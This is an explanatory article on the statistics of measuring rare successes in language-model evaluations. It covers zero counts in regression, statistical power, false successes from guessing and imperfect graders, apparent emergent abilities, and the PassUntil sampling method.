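Many researchers fit such trends by taking the logarithm of each observed rate and drawing the least-squares line through the points. This method fails when a rate is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The problem is also common outside AI. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) surveyed 133 articles that used logarithmic or related models and found zeros in the data of 48. Among these, 48% added a constant before taking logarithms, 35% used Poisson or similar regressions and 31% dropped the zeros.

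Dropping the zeros keeps small models in the fit only when they were lucky. In the five-model example, the smallest model scores zero in 82% of tests. When it succeeds, its observed rate is at least 1 in 2,000, five times its true rate, so its point lies too high and flattens the line. The fitted exponent then averages about 0.7 instead of 1. The average over all tests is about 0.9, because most tests drop the smallest model, which then can't distort the line.

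Adding a constant keeps the zeros on the chart, but at a height that depends on the constant. The table compares the methods for two plausible results of the five-model test, both with a true exponent of 1. The first result is close to the expected counts. In the second, the smallest model gets one lucky success.

| Method | Successes 0, 1, 3, 13, 51 | Successes 1, 1, 3, 13, 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on logs, zeros dropped | 0.96 | 0.75 |
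| Least squares on logs, 0.001% added to each rate | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| Least squares on logs, 0.01% added | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Least squares on logs, 0.1% added | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Poisson likelihood | 1.01 | 0.92 |

For the first result, adding a constant gives an exponent between 0.59 and 1.32, depending on the constant. A constant of 0.01% works well only because it equals the smallest model's true rate, which a tester wouldn't know. The estimate that drops zeros falls from 0.96 to 0.75 with a single extra success in 10,000 attempts, because least squares gives a point based on one success as much weight as a point based on 51.

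The likelihood fit never takes the logarithm of an observed count. For a model with no successes, the probability of that result is e^(−*μᵢ*), so its term in the log-likelihood is −*μᵢ*. The probability is 82% if the line predicts 0.2 successes, but about 1 in 22,000 if it predicts ten. Zeros from large tests therefore pull the line down strongly, while zeros from small tests hardly affect it.

*A Simulation Study of the Performance of Statistical Models for Count Outcomes* (2023) found that, for data on health behaviour, linear models of the raw counts could give valid results and generally had more power than linear models of their logarithms. However, a straight line through raw success rates would fit a family of models poorly if each model succeeds four times as often as the one before.

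### Differences that are not significant

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. As Gan explains, the test may instead have been too small to detect how they differ. Suppose one model succeeds four times in 10,000 attempts and another six times. The difference is nowhere near significant, but the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the second model's success rate to the first's runs from about 0.36 to 7.2, so either model could be much better than the other.

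Some researchers had claimed that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, improves single attempts but leaves the model behind the original when both get many attempts at each question. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared one such pair of models, using 1,000 questions and 256 attempts per question for each model. With many attempts, the trained model's average was slightly lower than the original's, but the difference wasn't significant. This is poor evidence against the claim, because simulations based on statistical models fitted to the data showed that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would have required 8,000 questions.

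Gan warns that power calculated from the observed difference after a test adds little to the *p*-value. This objection partly applies to Yang's figure of 21%, because the simulations used the same data, but the estimate of 8,000 questions is still useful for planning the next test. A confidence interval is better for interpreting a finished test, since it gives the range of differences compatible with the data.

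Showing that two models are nearly equal requires a narrow confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates. If the rates are identical, showing that neither model is more than 20% better than the other takes about 515 successes from each, with a 5% error rate on each side and 80% power. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about 515,000 attempts per model.

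## Guessing and grading errors at low success rates

The calculations so far treat every success as real, but a rare success may be false, meaning that the grader marks an attempt as correct even though the model lacks the ability being tested. Answers in the AIME competition, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a small model that knows no mathematics could still have a success rate of about 0.1% by guessing at random.

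### The observed rate with false successes

From here on, *p* stands for the rate of real successes only. Let *s* be the chance that the grader accepts a real success, and *f* the false success rate, which is the chance that any other attempt passes anyway. The observed rate then averages

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for tests in which one language model grades another. They show that an imperfect grader inflates low scores and deflates high ones. With *f* = 30% and *s* = 90%, the raw score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75%. Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen devised it for medical screening tests:

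*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The correction removes the bias but leaves the scatter in the number of false successes. If *p* is well below *f*, nearly all the recorded successes are false, and the standard error of the observed rate is about √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). Real successes raise the observed rate above *f* by only *p*(*s* − *f*). As in the comparison of two models, this difference must be 2.80 standard errors for 80% power, so

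*n* = 7.85 × *f*(1 − *f*) / ((*s* − *f*)²*p*²),

or about 7.85*f*/*p*² if *f* is small and the grader accepts nearly all real successes.

Suppose *f* is known to be 0.1% and *p* is 0.01%. The formula gives about 785,000 attempts, which would produce about 785 false successes and 79 real ones. The number of false successes typically varies by 28 from one test to the next, so the 79 real successes are 2.8 times the typical variation. With a perfect grader, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

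The gap widens as successes get rarer, because false successes make *n* grow with 1/*p*² instead of 1/*p*. At a real success rate of 0.001%, a perfect grader needs about 300,000 attempts, while a grader with a false success rate of 0.1% needs about 78 million. Rejecting right answers matters much less. A grader that rejects a fifth of them but never accepts a wrong answer needs 25% more attempts than a perfect grader.

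### Estimating the false success rate

Usually *f* is unknown, and measuring it takes more attempts. One way to measure it is to run a control that cannot have the ability, such as an untrained model. Both counts vary by chance, so if the control and the model being tested make the same number of attempts, each needs about 1.6 million in the example above. The total is over three million, four times as many as when *f* is known.

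Another method is to have people label a sample of answers and count how many wrong ones the grader accepts. When *p* is small, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected estimate reduces to

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *m* is the number of wrong answers in the labelled sample. The second term doesn't shrink however many attempts the model makes. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers give an interval narrower than ten percentage points, which may be enough for ordinary scores. But if *f* is 0.1%, 200 wrong answers measure it with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, which is 22 times a real success rate of 0.01%. Most such samples would contain no false success at all. Even with unlimited attempts by the model, people would have to label about 785,000 wrong answers.

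### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test has a very large *f*, 25% with four options. A model that knows 1.3% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 26%. Distinguishing 26% from the known guessing rate of 25% takes 7.85 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01², or about 14,700 questions. If the model had to write out its answers and guessing never worked, about 220 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

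Small models can therefore improve a good deal while their scores stay at chance. If three models can answer 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.6% of the questions without guessing, their expected scores are 25.1%, 25.3% and 26.2%. Pure guessing on a 1,000-question test gives scores from about 22% to 28%, so all three models would appear to be guessing, although the largest can answer 16 times as many questions without guessing as the smallest.

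Repeated attempts at a few questions don't solve this problem, because 25% is an average over many questions. A model that is guessing rarely picks each option equally often. It may tend to pick the third option, or whichever option shares words with the question, so its chance of success might be 60% on one question and 5% on the next. Repetition measures those chances precisely, but the model may still average above 25% on a set of 100 questions if the correct options happen to be ones it tends to pick.

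If the chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of at least two points, however many times the model attempts each question. Detecting a one-point gain would then take at least 3,100 different questions. Shuffling the answer options before each attempt removes the effect of a model's tendency to choose a certain position, but not the effect of a tendency to choose certain wording.

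### Guessable answers to open questions

Open-ended questions also have a guessing floor, and it can be higher than uniform guessing would suggest. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training data would score 2.6% on the test. The paper also tested checkpoints from the training of a three-billion-parameter model. Three of them were already past the point where scores begin to rise, judging by results that included larger models, but all three still scored below 3%. Without the larger models, they would have seemed to have no ability.

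Telling a score of 3% from a known floor of 2.6% would take about 12,000 questions, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319. The floor can also rise with training. When Snell and colleagues trained models further on a task's own examples, the flat part of the curve rose, probably because the models learned which answers were common. Comparing such a model with the floor for models without this training could overstate its skill.

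A few guessable questions can dominate an average when real successes are rare. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers until one passed, up to 100,000 times per question on some tests. One test, Emoji Movie, asks for the film a row of emojis describes, and the grader accepted any output containing the title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", which a model can easily produce by accident. Hu and colleagues found that small and large models passed these questions at similar rates, and removed nine of the original 50 questions.

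They also removed three of 50 questions about dates, because a model could copy the answer from the question. One of the three mentions a meeting "tomorrow, 10/16/1924" and then asks for tomorrow's date.

These removals matter because the smallest success rates in the study were around 1 in 100,000. If one of 50 questions had a false success rate of 0.1%, it would add 2 in 100,000 to the average, which is more than the real rate.

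If researchers removed every question on which larger models did no better, scores on the remaining questions would almost automatically improve with model size. Hu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by identifying common-word titles with a standard language-processing toolkit, which doesn't depend on any model's score. They also limited their method to tasks on which random guessing never succeeds, because noise from guessing on multiple-choice questions could hide the progress of small models.

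### Graders that accept wrong answers

Programming tests leave little room for lucky guesses, but a wrong program may pass if the test cases don't expose its mistake. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and ran them on extended versions with many more test cases. The programs written by weaker models failed the extended tests more often.

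More sampling does not raise the share of passes that are real, which stays at *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* = 0.01%, *f* = 0.1% and *s* near one, only 9% of passes are real. Stroebl and colleagues found that when the original tests were used to choose which program to submit, some weak models could not match a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

Guessing and grading errors especially affect scores that count a question as solved when any attempt passes. If a model can't solve a question but each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing through a lucky guess or a grading error, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to in 10,000.

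The false success rate also differs between models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes are presumably subtler, so a short test catches fewer of them. This finding is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of passes that are false. If a weak model has *p* = 1% and *f* = 1.5%, about 60% of its passes are false, compared with 3% for a strong model with *p* = 90% and *f* = 31%.

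A rising observed rate across a model family could therefore come partly from a rising *f*. Correcting every model with the same *f* would then produce a false trend or hide a real one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that on biology questions, one grader's *s* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

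Language models are particularly poor graders of rare successes. Iyengar analyzed eight such graders on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems. On average, they accepted 93.1% of right answers but also 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote of nine judgments raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, voting reduced false acceptances by a quarter, so its value depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes.

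The table applies the formula to a model with a real success rate of 0.01%. Every row below the first assumes that *f* is known and that attempts are independent, which for multiple choice means asking a different question each time.

| Source of false successes | *f* | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (95% chance of one success) | 0% | 30,000 |
| Random choice of a number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 785,000 |
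| HumanEval's original tests, Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 12 million |
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 260 million |
| Language models grading MATH-500 | 50.7% | 1.1 billion |

A correct final answer can also be a false success if the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people look for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions that automatic grading had marked correct. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the share of flawed solutions was higher on harder tests. It was also much higher when any correct answer among many attempts counted than when a scoring model picked one answer.

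The count of flawed solutions may overstate guessing, because it includes any solution that skips essential steps, even if the model could have supplied them. Model size alone did not determine the share of flawed solutions. On AIME problems, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share than a general model with 70 billion.

### Checking whether rare successes are real

A control should imitate guessing as closely as possible. Grading random text or the output of an untrained model shows how often the grader accepts nonsense. For numerical answers, a better control is to grade the model's answers against the wrong questions, because this preserves the model's tendency to give common numbers. Neither control detects answers that are nearly right, such as programs that fail only on unusual inputs, so a low acceptance rate on a control doesn't prove that the model's successes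 are real.

The control also needs enough attempts. Even with 30,000 attempts each, three successes for the model and none for the control would be weak evidence of a difference under the exact test used earlier to compare pairs of models.

Reading the successes often takes far less work than estimating *f*. In the example with *p* = 0.01% and *f* = 0.1%, a test of 30,000 attempts produces about 33 successes, of which three are real on average. A careful reader who can tell the real successes from the false ones acts as a perfect grader, so the test no longer needs 785,000 attempts. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues reported scores of 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% for three sizes of the LLaMA 2 model and treated all three as roughly random. With 5,000 test problems, those scores correspond to two, two and eight passing programs. Someone could read all twelve programs,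 and would need to, because APPS is among the benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues identify as having incomplete tests.

Software is a poor substitute for a human reader. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was bad at spotting flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Brown and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt MATH problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point, to 41.4%, when majority voting or a scoring model chose the answer.

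A reader can't always tell whether a success is real either. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false passes and found errors such as a program that turned decimals into whole numbers. They also noted that some tasks don't specify how to treat unusual inputs, so a program that fails the stricter tests may be a reasonable answer. If an output is only a letter or a number, a reader can't tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

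New questions can help in that case. If a model occasionally solves an addition problem because the answer is a number it often produces, it should do no better than the control on new problems with different answers. New questions are also the right ones for testing a rule that removes guessable questions, because researchers can fix the rule on the old set before they see results on the new one.

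## How limited testing makes gradual improvement look like a jump

Even if every recorded success is real, a chart of steadily improving models can stay flat for most sizes and then climb steeply. Exact-match grading makes the smaller models' success rates very low, a small test measures those rates as zero, and a linear scale makes any nonzero rates hard to distinguish from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues gave this explanation in their 2023 paper.

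### From one token to a whole answer

As models get larger, the probability they give the correct next token usually rises gradually. Researchers track this with the loss, the average of −ln(probability of the correct token), which tends to fall as a power of model size. Schaeffer and colleagues assume such a power law in their example, so the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly towards 100% as model size increases.

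If each of an answer's *L* tokens is right with probability *t*, whatever the others are, the success rate under exact match is

*p* = *t*ᴸ.

The table applies this to five models and answers of ten tokens. The last two columns give the range that contains 95% of scores.

| Per-token accuracy | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Score on 100 questions | Score on 100,000 questions |
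|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 91% | 0% to 1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 55% | 0% to 2% | 0.56% to 0.65% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 6% | 0% to 6% | 2.7% to 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | under 0.01% | 5% to 17% | 10.5% to 10.9% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | under 0.01% | 26% to 44% | 34.6% to 35.2% |

Per-token accuracy less than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the success rate grows more than 350-fold. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%, so the weakest model nearly always scores zero, and the two weakest both score zero about half the time. Typical scores would be 0%, 0%, 3%, 11% and 35%, and a reader could easily conclude that the ability first appears in the third model. With 100,000 questions, all five scores are above zero and clearly different.

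The 2023 paper *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* tested GPT-3 on only the first 100 questions of each arithmetic set because access to the model was limited.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent and equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues defend it as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published charts, but acknowledge that both assumptions are false. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), for example, two models confidently gave the right first digit of 592 × 392, although language models most likely can't work out such a product in a single step.

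Average per-token accuracy gives only a rough idea of the success rate, because differences between tokens lower the success rate and differences between questions raise it. If five of the ten tokens have an accuracy of 0.9 and the other five 0.5, the average is 0.7, but the success rate is 1.8% instead of the 2.8% expected if every token had an accuracy of 0.7. If accuracy is 0.9 on every token of half the questions and 0.5 on every token of the rest, the average is again 0.7, but the success rate is 17.5%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) warns of a similar error in tests that allow *k* attempts per question, where putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ overstates the share of questions that a model will solve.

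### Linear and logarithmic charts

Testing with more questions doesn't remove the jump from a linear chart. The score rises by 0.5, 2.2, 7.9 and 24.1 percentage points from one model to the next, so each step is at least three times as large as the one before. If the chart is 10 centimetres tall and runs from 0% to 100%, the five success rates in the table lie 0.1, 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 millimetres above the bottom. The first two points would practically touch the axis even if the test had measured them perfectly.

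On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The steps are factors of 6.2, 4.7, 3.8 and 3.2, so the line is steepest among the weakest models and gradually levels off.

Both charts are accurate. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.6% matters little to someone deciding whether to use a model, and the linear chart reflects that. But judging whether the larger models' success was foreseeable requires the logarithmic chart, because it shows whether the small models were already improving.

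A logarithmic chart can mislead too. A model with no successes can only be shown as an upper limit or left out. False successes also keep the line flat until real successes become about as common as false ones, and the climb that follows can look like the start of an ability.

### How the threshold depends on the number of attempts

Combining the power law for the loss with exact-match grading gives a formula for the success rate of a model with *N* parameters:

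*p*(*N*) = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ).

The exponent *a* describes how quickly the loss shrinks as models grow, and *c* depends on the length and difficulty of the answers. A test with *n* attempts will produce one success on average if *p* = 1/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *cN*⁻ᵃ = ln *n*, and solving for *N* gives the threshold size

*N*\* = (*c* / ln *n*)^(1/*a*).

A model of this size has about a 63% chance of scoring above zero. The threshold for a 95% chance is somewhat higher, with ln(*n*/3) in place of ln *n*.

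Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts doubles ln *n*, which lowers the threshold model size by a factor of 2^(1/*a*), or 16 when *a* = 0.25. Suppose a model family has this exponent and its one-billion-parameter model succeeds on 1% of attempts. The threshold then depends on the number of attempts as follows.

| Attempts | Size at which one success is expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 198 million |
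| 10,000 | 63 million |
| 100,000 | 26 million |
| 1,000,000 | 12 million |

The models are the same in every row, so a claim that an ability emerges at one billion parameters is incomplete unless it states the number of attempts. The first tenfold increase in attempts lowers the threshold by a factor of five, but the last lowers it by a factor of only two.

The formula also limits the earlier straight-line regression on logarithms, because it gives a curve on those axes. The curve's slope is *a* × (−ln *p*), which for *a* = 0.25 is 1.7 at a success rate of 0.1% and 0.6 at 10%. A straight line fitted to the larger models would therefore overestimate the success rates of the smallest ones.

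### Steep jumps and small shifts

The exponent *a* determines both how far extra attempts move the threshold and how steeply scores rise after it. The last column of the next table uses the sizes of the two largest GPT-3 models, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a significant jump between those two models on its arithmetic tasks.

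| *a* | Threshold falls by, from 100 to 10,000 attempts | Growth in size needed to go from 1% to 50% | Largest possible gain from 13 to 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 170 million times | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 1,900 times | 23 points |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 44 times | 45 points |
| 1 | 2 times | 6.6 times | 75 points |

Extra attempts thus move the threshold further when scores rise more slowly. If a model family's score rose from 10% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the formula would need an exponent of about 0.9. Testing that family with 100 times as many questions would only halve the threshold size. Small tests can make a gradual rise seem to start later than it does, but they can't make a very slow rise look steep.

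Measured exponents for ordinary text are low. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models from four families and recorded how often the correct next token was the model's top choice, the one greedy decoding selects. The negative logarithm of that share fell as a power of model size, with exponents from about 0.05 to 0.13. Under the formula, with an exponent of 0.1, 100 times as many attempts would lower the threshold about a thousandfold, but scores would also rise too slowly to look like a jump. For the formula to produce a steep jump, accuracy on the task's own tokens must improve much faster with size than accuracy on text in general. That may well happen for arithmetic, which makes up only a small part of most training text.

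On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, Yue and colleagues' formula doesn't support their conclusion that longer answers make the transition sharper. Answer length *L* only multiplies *c*, which moves the whole curve towards larger models by a factor of *L*^(1/*a*) without changing its shape. At *a* = 0.25, doubling answer length moves the curve 16-fold, which exactly cancels the effect of going from 100 attempts to 10,000. Longer answers can still make the transition look more abrupt on a chart, because more of the models then fall on the flat part of the curve.

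### The GPT-3 arithmetic experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

The researchers first rescored the same model answers with a different metric. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. They then used token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. This distance is roughly *L*(1 − *t*), so it falls in proportion to the per-token error rate. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

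Next they kept exact match as the metric and generated more test questions. On both tasks, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *t*ᴸ predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The paper does not state how many questions were generated, so readers can't calculate intervals for the lowest scores. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a multiplication test with one attempt at each has a resolution of 0.012% at best. Four-digit addition has 81 million pairs, so the number of possible questions is not a practical limit. A program that always answered 10,999, the most common sum, would be right once in 9,000 questions, so a model with a success rate of 0.1% would be well above chance.

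Other GPT-3 results fit a constant per-token accuracy less well. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the largest model's scores as 80.4% for adding three-digit numbers, 25.5% for four-digit numbers and 9.3% for five-digit numbers. If all digits of an answer were equally hard, those scores would imply a per-digit accuracy above 90% for the three-digit sums and below 70% for the five-digit ones. Each digit seems to be harder to get right in longer sums, which also have more digits.

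### Jumps in other tests

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query some models, so for those they analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise.

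This supports the view that scoring rules matter, though the 92% figure alone is weak evidence, because if most tasks use those two rules, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. A more direct comparison used the LaMDA family, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option. Sample size has little to do with that result. However many questions are asked, a model that raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 30% gets no credit under multiple-choice grading while it gives another option 40%.

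The same researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly with size when judged by average error, but abruptly when judged by how many pictures had an error below a chosen cutoff. Another network recognised handwritten digits with steadily rising accuracy, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when it got credit only for classifying ten out of ten correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the models, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

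### Three causes of an apparent jump

Schaeffer and colleagues name three reasons gradual improvement can look like a jump: a scoring rule that distorts per-token error rates, too few test questions to measure small models, and too few large models. They call the scoring rule the primary cause and the shortage of questions secondary. The shortage of large models appears in their mathematical section, and an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, listed it with the shortage of questions as a partial cause.

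The original GPT-3 arithmetic tests had 2,000 questions per task, so scores moved in steps of 0.05%, and any model with a success rate above 0.15% had at least a 95% chance of answering at least one correctly. Low rates on those tests would probably have looked like zero mainly because the results were plotted on a linear axis. Sample size matters more when a test has 100 questions, or when the dispute is about models whose success rates are far below 0.1%.

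The gap between model sizes probably contributed to the apparent jump as well. GPT-3's largest model scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. If success rates on that task followed the formula with *a* = 0.25, the four models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested would score 0.3%, 1.5%, 6.2% and 29.2%. Most of the rise would come between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold increase in size with no tested model in between. Testing several models in that range would turn the last steep segment into a gentler curve.

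The three causes need different remedies. A softer scoring rule shows progress on partly correct answers, more questions show rare complete successes, and more models show what happens between the existing sizes. For example, with the success rates in the first table of this section, an unlimited number of questions would give every model a score above zero, but the linear chart would look almost the same.

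### Whether the smooth curve holds at low success rates

Newer and larger studies support the formula, though mostly at success rates that are easy to measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On 12 benchmarks, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell roughly as a power of training computation, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. This relationship has the same form as the threshold formula, with computation in place of model size. It predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation to within about two percentage points on average.

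However, Krajewski and colleagues left models that scored less than five points above chance out of the curve fit for those predictions, because such scores were too noisy. An average error of two points is also large compared with a success rate of 0.1%. The study therefore supports a smooth rise above about 5% but gives little evidence about the range where small tests produce scores of zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the same gap. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on parts of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, using a power law for the average logarithm of the success rate. It used only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts, because very low rates were "difficult or impossible to estimate". It also excluded the 15 hardest problems. This selection removes the problems where it is hardest to tell whether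 a small model with no successes would succeed if given more attempts.

Progress before a model's first correct answers may also come in stages. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) examined how GPT-3 models of different sizes assigned probabilities to possible answers to 6 times 4. The smallest favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. A pass-or-fail test would fail both the smallest and the middle models, even though the middle models seem to have learned something new about the question. A single, smoothly improving per-token accuracy doesn't describe that change well.

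### How far the argument goes

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and they accept that others might be abrupt. They note that several model families with reported jumps were private, so outside researchers could not test them. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such arguments do not convincingly debunk emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some jumps persist under continuous scoring.

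In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Schaeffer made a stronger claim than the paper does. He attributed the apparent emergence of abilities entirely to the choice of metric and said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, people should be able to see it coming.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, compares a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can ruin the result, so exact match may be the right measure for them. If nobody knows how to divide a task into simpler steps before a model solves it, we may not be able to predict which tasks the next model will solve,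 even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

Forecasts from small models can also fail when the success rates are well measured. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar curve to the success rates of Pythia models on 128 GSM8K problems, across about five orders of magnitude of training computation. With one attempt per problem, the exponent for computation was about 0.12. If training data grow in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of size, so this corresponds to an *a* of about 0.24. The curve followed the trend reasonably well, but forecasts for the largest model were reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its computation. Curves fitted only to smaller models gave unstable results.

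## Sampling until the model succeeds

Giving every question the same number of attempts is inefficient. Suppose a model answers one question half the time and another once in 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts at each, it will produce about 5,000 successes on the easy question, far more than anyone needs, and about one on the hard question. If the tester instead keeps sampling until both questions have produced the same number of successes, the two estimates have similar relative precision. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) points out that no fixed number of attempts can guarantee a chosen relative accuracy for every possible success rate, so the number has to depend on the results. (The paper deals with the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are almost equal to *p* when successes are rare.)

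### How PassUntil works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* and called the method PassUntil. They published a later version of the paper in 2024 as *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*.

For each question, PassUntil samples and grades answers one at a time until *r* of them pass. It then takes *r*/*K* as the question's success rate, where *K* is the total number of attempts. The score for the whole test is the average of these rates. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 to save computing time, and gave up on a question after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tests.

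Without a cap, a question takes *r*/*p* attempts on average. For *r* = 1, that is two attempts at a success rate of 50% and 100,000 at a rate of 0.001%. The method's resolution is infinite, as the authors describe it, only if sampling can go on forever. With a cap of 100,000 attempts, the lowest nonzero estimate for a single question is 1 in 100,000. A model with a success rate of 0.001% on each of 41 questions would make about 2.6 million attempts and still have no successes on 37% of the questions.

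The method also depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, because sampling stops at the first answer the grader accepts, even if that answer is wrong. If 0.001% of samples are correct answers and 0.1% are wrong answers that the grader accepts, the first accepted answer is wrong 99% of the time.

Hu and colleagues first tried repeated sampling on four public models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With one attempt at each of 41 film questions, no model solved any. With 100 attempts per question, each model solved between 2 and 12 questions at least once, and with 10,000 attempts, between 31 and 39. Some of these successes may have been luck, since the grader accepted any output containing the title. Still, in both model families, the larger model solved more questions than the smaller one.

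### Why *r*/*K* is too high on average

The number of attempts before the first success varies enormously. If *p* is 0.01%, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, but in about 1% of runs it comes within the first 100. The estimate 1/*K* is then at least 1%, a hundred times the true rate or more. Unlucky runs can't balance this, because an estimate can't fall below zero. Over many runs with *r* = 1, the average of 1/*K* is

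*p* ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is 9.2 times the true rate when *p* is 0.01%. The luckiest 1% of runs supply more than half of that average.

When a tester runs PassUntil once per question, the estimate *r*/*K* is higher than *p* on average. The first version of Hu and colleagues' paper includes a proof that PassUntil is unbiased, but the proof shows only that *r* divided by the average of *K* equals *p*. The final version correctly calls *r*/*K* a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but such estimates can be biased.

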